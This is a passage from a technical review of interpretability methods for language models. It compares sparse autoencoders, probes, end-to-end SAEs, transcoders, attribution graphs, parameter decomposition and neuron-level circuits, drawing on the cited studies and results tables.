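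Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can push an activation far from anything the model normally encounters. Models rescale activations to a standard length before most computations. Suppose steering changes the French contract's activation from (4, 3, 0) to (40, 3, 0). Scaling it back to its original length of 5 gives about (4.99, 0.37, 0), so the French component falls from 3 to 0.37 even though its direction is orthogonal to the legal one. If the model then stops writing French, that doesn't show that the legal latent normally controls language. Rescaling probably wasn't the main cause of the side effects that Mueller and colleagues found, because it would usually make the combined effect of two latents differ from the sum of their separate effects.

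Steering can also fail because it produces unnatural activations. A latent may point in a useful direction, but steering too strongly along it can turn the text into nonsense. Steering less strongly, or along the feature manifold as in Bhalla and colleagues' temperature experiment, might work better. Engels and colleagues edited the weekday circle by moving from one day's position to another's, which kept that part of the activation close to natural values.

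### Detecting known concepts and finding unknown ones

Detection avoids these problems because it does not intervene on the model. SAEs also seemed to have an advantage for detection. A probe trained on raw activations can learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as the writing style of the harmful examples. If a few latents represent the real concept, a classifier that uses only those latents should be more accurate when the data change.

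In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this advantage by comparing classifiers built on SAE latents with simple classifiers built on raw activations, using 113 datasets. They tested both under ordinary conditions and with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE classifiers won on some datasets, but adding them to the simple methods a researcher could choose from did not improve results overall.

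Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in 2025 when it tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. A linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. Single latents did much worse. Classifiers with about twenty latents fitted the training data well but did clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds of request, where SAEs should have helped most. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team made SAE research a lower priority as a result.

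Mueller and colleagues also found that probes identified their four concepts much better than SAEs did. They recommend supervised methods to anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for. But most of the methods they tested, including probes, got worse once the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5.

Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that SAEs are often a poor choice for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so researchers must already have the concept in mind. An SAE needs no labels and can suggest thousands of candidate concepts. On this view, AxBench and the probing studies tested SAEs on tasks where labelled examples were available, which removed the main advantage of SAEs.

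Gurnee and colleagues made such a discovery when ten latents led them to the character-count curve. But researchers still need to check what an SAE suggests, because the "reasoning" latents that Ma and colleagues studied turned out to respond to stock phrases. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can collect examples of the concept and use them to train a probe that detects it or to compute a difference in means for steering. Neither method depends on the latent's own direction being right.

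## Decompositions trained on the model's computation

Researchers train an ordinary SAE on activations and find out afterwards whether its latents matter to the output. Several newer methods use the model's own computation in training. Some came from Apollo Research, where researchers doubted that activations alone could reveal the units a model uses.

### Training an SAE on the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, kept the SAE's architecture and changed its loss. They put the SAE's reconstruction into the frozen model in place of the activation and run the remaining layers. If $\mathbf{y}$ is the model's original set of next-token probabilities and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the set it produces from the reconstruction, the loss is

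$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}},\mathbf{y})+\phi\,\lVert\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_1$$

The first term, the KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The second is the usual sparsity penalty, with strength $\phi$. The loss does not reward reconstructing the activation itself, so a single latent that reads the one direction affecting the output would be enough for the ten neurons that together compute $x^2$ in the earlier example.

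Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small that harm the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| SAE | L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needs about twice as many active latents as the other two, which means that much of what it represents must contribute little to the predictions. The pattern was similar at layers 2 and 10. The SAE in the last row had automatic label scores no worse than the ordinary one's, but end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

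The plain end-to-end SAE's reconstructions lead to the right output, but the activations in the layers between the SAE and the output are far from the original ones, which suggests that the model is computing the output differently. Its latents also differ a lot between random seeds. Many dictionaries can produce the same output, so this version improves causal relevance but makes the decomposition less unique.

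The SAE in the last row has an extra term that penalises differences at every later layer:

$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(k)}-\mathbf{x}^{(k)}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ sets the strength of the term. With this term, later activations stay about as close to the originals as they do with an ordinary SAE, and SAEs trained from different seeds again learn similar latents. Many of the new SAE's decoder directions resemble those of the ordinary SAE, but a separate group looks very different. The term may also bring back some latents that matter less to the output, since it rewards matching everything in the later layers.

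End-to-end training still rewards merging features and absorption. If a dictionary with either fault gives the same reconstruction as one without it, the model's output is also the same, and the faulty dictionary still has the lower sparsity penalty. Decoder directions were somewhat less crowded in the end-to-end dictionaries, which suggests less feature splitting, but each latent is still a single direction, and the dictionary doesn't specify how the latents are related.

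### Predicting what a layer does

To trace a computation with SAEs, researchers have to work out how latents before an MLP (a layer's block of neurons) affect latents after it. This is difficult because the neurons' response isn't linear. A transcoder avoids the problem by taking the MLP's input and predicting its output from a few active latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=\lVert\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})-\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_1$$

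A transcoder doesn't need to represent variation in the MLP's input that has no effect on the MLP's output. But it has to reproduce all of that output, including any part that later layers don't use.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use transcoders to trace circuits, which are sets of connected units that together produce a behaviour. Suppose an early latent has the value $f_i$ and writes along $\mathbf{d}_i$, and a later latent reads with the encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_j$. Leaving aside attention and rescaling, the early latent adds

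$$f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j)$$

to the later one's score. The first factor depends on the text, while the second is fixed by the weights and holds for every prompt. SAE latents on either side of an MLP have no such fixed connection. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the method to the circuit with which GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year.

Crosscoders, whose dictionaries span several layers, show which properties persist from one layer to the next. They are still trained to reconstruct activations, so the third objection applies to them much as it does to SAEs. A cross-layer transcoder combines the ideas behind crosscoders and transcoders. Each latent reads the activation at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

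### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used cross-layer transcoders to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method works on one prompt at a time:

1. Replace the output of every MLP with the transcoder's prediction. The result is called the replacement model.
2. Add an error term wherever the prediction differs from the real MLP output. If the MLP produces (4, 3, 0) and the transcoder predicts (4, 2, 0), the error term is (0, 1, 0).
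3. Hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they had in the original run. The influence of one latent on another is then linear, and researchers can calculate it exactly.
4. Draw the latents as a graph with their influences as connections, and remove those that contribute little to the output.
5. Change some of the latents in the original model and check whether the later latents and the output respond as the graph predicts.

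One prompt was a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed two separate steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

With the error terms included, the replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The error terms are copied from the original run and would make up for even a very bad transcoder, so this match is not evidence that the graph is right. The main evidence for a graph is therefore the interventions in the last step, which have the same difficulties as interventions on SAE latents. A graph explains little if much of the influence comes from error terms. Because attention is held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

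### The right output by the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output well and still compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a short note from Anthropic that its author calls very preliminary, demonstrates this with a network that takes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder learns almost exactly these two latents per entry. Olah then repeated one input, $\mathbf{p}=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, in the transcoder's training data. The network processes $\mathbf{p}$ like any other input, but the transcoder learned a latent that fires on $\mathbf{p}$ and outputs $\mathbf{p}$. The ordinary latents for the first three entries shifted so that they no longer fired on $\mathbf{p}$. This is sparser because one latent fires instead of three. It happened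 even when $\mathbf{p}$ made up only 5 per cent of the data, and more repetition or a stronger sparsity penalty made it more likely.

In a simplified version, the special latent contributes $\mathbf{p}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}-2)$, and the shifted latents are inactive whenever the first three entries are equal. On $\mathbf{p}$, the special latent has the value 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is correct. If the first three entries are all 0.6, the latent's score is 1.8 − 2, which is negative, so the transcoder outputs zeros where the network outputs 0.6 in all three entries. Such inputs are rare in the training data, so they barely raise the average error.

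Olah suggests comparing Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the real network, each output depends only on its own input. At $\mathbf{p}$, the special latent makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three inputs, which puts a 1 in six places where the real table has a 0. Adding the squared difference between the two tables to the loss removed the special latent, although some of the ordinary ones remained slightly inaccurate.

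Matching the Jacobian may be harder in language models. A transcoder could imitate the right Jacobian with latents that have large weights but barely fire. In a model with superposition, the real Jacobian also contains interference that an explanation should leave out. Olah considers unfaithfulness to the model's computation more worrying than tiling, because splitting a curve into many latents makes it harder to understand but can still describe it accurately.

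Olah also notes that a transcoder for a single layer can't diverge very far from the model, since it has to match the model again after every step. Cross-layer transcoders can diverge further. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a two-layer toy network that determines whether $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. The trained transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so a graph based on them would omit the second step.

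The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut, because once a latent is active, writing to later layers adds little to the penalty. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer showed no such imbalance. These results fit the explanation, but nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 well enough to confirm it.

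Transcoders trained on the model's output can fail to learn what each MLP does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) tested such transcoders on all four MLPs of a small language model. When each transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training, the best set raised the prediction loss by only 0.18. When each received activations altered by the earlier transcoders, the increase was 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on the altered activations failed when given the original ones. If the transcoders had learned what each MLP does, changing the activations in this way should have made little difference.

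### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the model's weights directly, which avoids the need for a replacement model. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this approach, called parameter decomposition, and tried it on three toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute needed by testing the parts with random ablations, again on toy networks. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first to cover nearly all the weight matrices of a language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters.

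VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

$$\mathbf{W}\approx\sum_c\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

A subcomponent takes the dot product of the activation with $\mathbf{v}_c$ and writes the result along $\mathbf{u}_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For every token, a separate network gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The training then ablates subcomponents by using

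$$\mathbf{W}'=\sum_c m_c\,\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le1$$

in place of the original matrix. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay on. One with an importance of 0 may be on, off or anywhere between, and the output should be the same in every case. VPD picks some of the values $m_c$ at random and others by searching for the combination that damages the output most. Further penalties keep the importances low, discourage subcomponents from being important too often, and keep the part of $\mathbf{W}$ that the sum leaves out small.

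The clock circle from the section on tiling shows why this should prevent splitting. Suppose a matrix copies points in the circle's plane. Two subcomponents are enough, one for each coordinate. At the point (1, 0), the second contributes nothing whether it is on or off, so it passes the test. Now suppose the decomposition has 24 subcomponents, each copying one of the 24 hour directions. On any exact hour, a single subcomponent gives the correct output, which looks even sparser. But the other 23 then have an importance of 0, so the test can switch them on, and with all 24 on, the output is 12 times too long. An SAE is not tested this way, because its loss only checks the reconstruction from the latents that fire.

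The results largely support this. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with room for between about 19,000 and 156,000 subcomponents. Each run used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, while the number of live latents in transcoders grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57 per cent of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent of subcomponents between the smallest and largest VPD runs. The comparison of matches is weaker evidence than the comparison of counts, because subcomponents from different VPD runs seldom match closely at all.

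VPD may therefore find different parts each time, even though the number is steady. The researchers measured agreement between random seeds by averaging each vector's cosine similarity with its closest match in another run.

| Decomposition | Average closest match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on MLP outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |
| VPD, reading and writing vectors | 0.52 and 0.48 |
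| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |

Methods trained only on the final output, such as Braun and colleagues' plain end-to-end SAE, agree least between seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they don't think agreement between seeds should be the main goal. They may be right, but accepting their view means giving up on canonical units in the sense of a unique set.

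VPD offers evidence of causal relevance that SAEs don't, because its training includes ablation. About 205 of the roughly 10,000 live subcomponents have any importance on an average token. Using only those raises the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the model had reached after about 12 per cent of its own training. However, VPD doesn't fully pass the ablation test, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 when the search for a damaging combination ran for 20 steps, but 25 when it ran for 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, since a search can exploit tiny interference that never matters in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

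VPD also handles attention, which transcoders for MLPs leave out. In one layer, a pair of subcomponents makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and ablating one of the pair greatly reduced that attention. In another test, which the researchers chose because it looked easy, they rewrote a subcomponent involved in emoticons so that the model would complete them with "o". The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects.

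There are fewer results on geometry. Parameter decomposition has recovered mechanisms with several dimensions in toy models. In a language model, each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to one, so a mechanism that acts on a whole curve would have to be a cluster of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for such clustering but rarely used it and didn't tune it carefully. Some subcomponents also seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of the dot product between the input and the direction they read from.

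### Whether plain neurons are enough

All these methods assume that a model's own neurons are poor units for tracing computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using a test on Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to continue phrases such as "The parents" with a verb that agrees. The researchers look for the smallest set of units that accounts for the model's preference for "are" over "is". A set is faithful if the preference survives when they set all other units of the same kind to their average values. They also ablate the set itself, which should remove the preference if nothing important is missing.

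About 200 MLP neurons, out of some 459,000 in the model, scored close to perfect on both measures. SAE circuits of the same quality were no smaller. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs. Those studies used the MLP's output, where a final matrix has already mixed the neurons together, which made circuits about 100 times as large. The studies also estimated each unit's influence with an older method that is noisier than RelP. With the older method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents, but RelP eliminated this difference.

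Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas question. Their method found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with transcoders. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' labels. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

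This is consistent with the finding that neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron with several meanings can still have one clear role in a question about capitals. Small circuits show only that few neurons matter for a given task, and someone monitoring a neuron across all kinds of text would still see its other meanings. The agreement task is also simple, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But neurons need no further training, leave no reconstruction error and don't change with a random seed, so any learned dictionary should have to outperform them.

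### How the methods compare

| Method | Geometry | Uniqueness | Causal relevance | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAEs | Separate directions, slightly less crowded | Seeds disagree unless later layers must match too | About half the active latents for the same prediction loss | GPT-2 small |
| Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs | Crosscoder latents led researchers to the character-count curve | Transcoder latents split as the dictionary grows | Interventions test each graph, but the mechanism can be wrong | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
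| Parameter decomposition | Mechanisms with several dimensions, in toy models | Steady number of parts, but different parts in each run | Ablation is part of training, with limited robustness | 67 million parameters |
| MLP neurons | Separate units with no stated arrangement | Units fixed by the model, though their selection depends on the method | About 200 neurons account for verb agreement | Gemma 2 9B |

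Training on the model's computation helps least with feature geometry. A loss on the output can show that a model needs the weekday circle, but that loss alone can't distinguish two coordinates from seven separate latents, because both can produce the same output. Researchers could use this loss to train subspace SAEs, which keep a curve's directions in one group, or Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption. Neither decomposition would be unique, and both methods would need the extra loss term for later layers to keep the model from reaching its output by another route.
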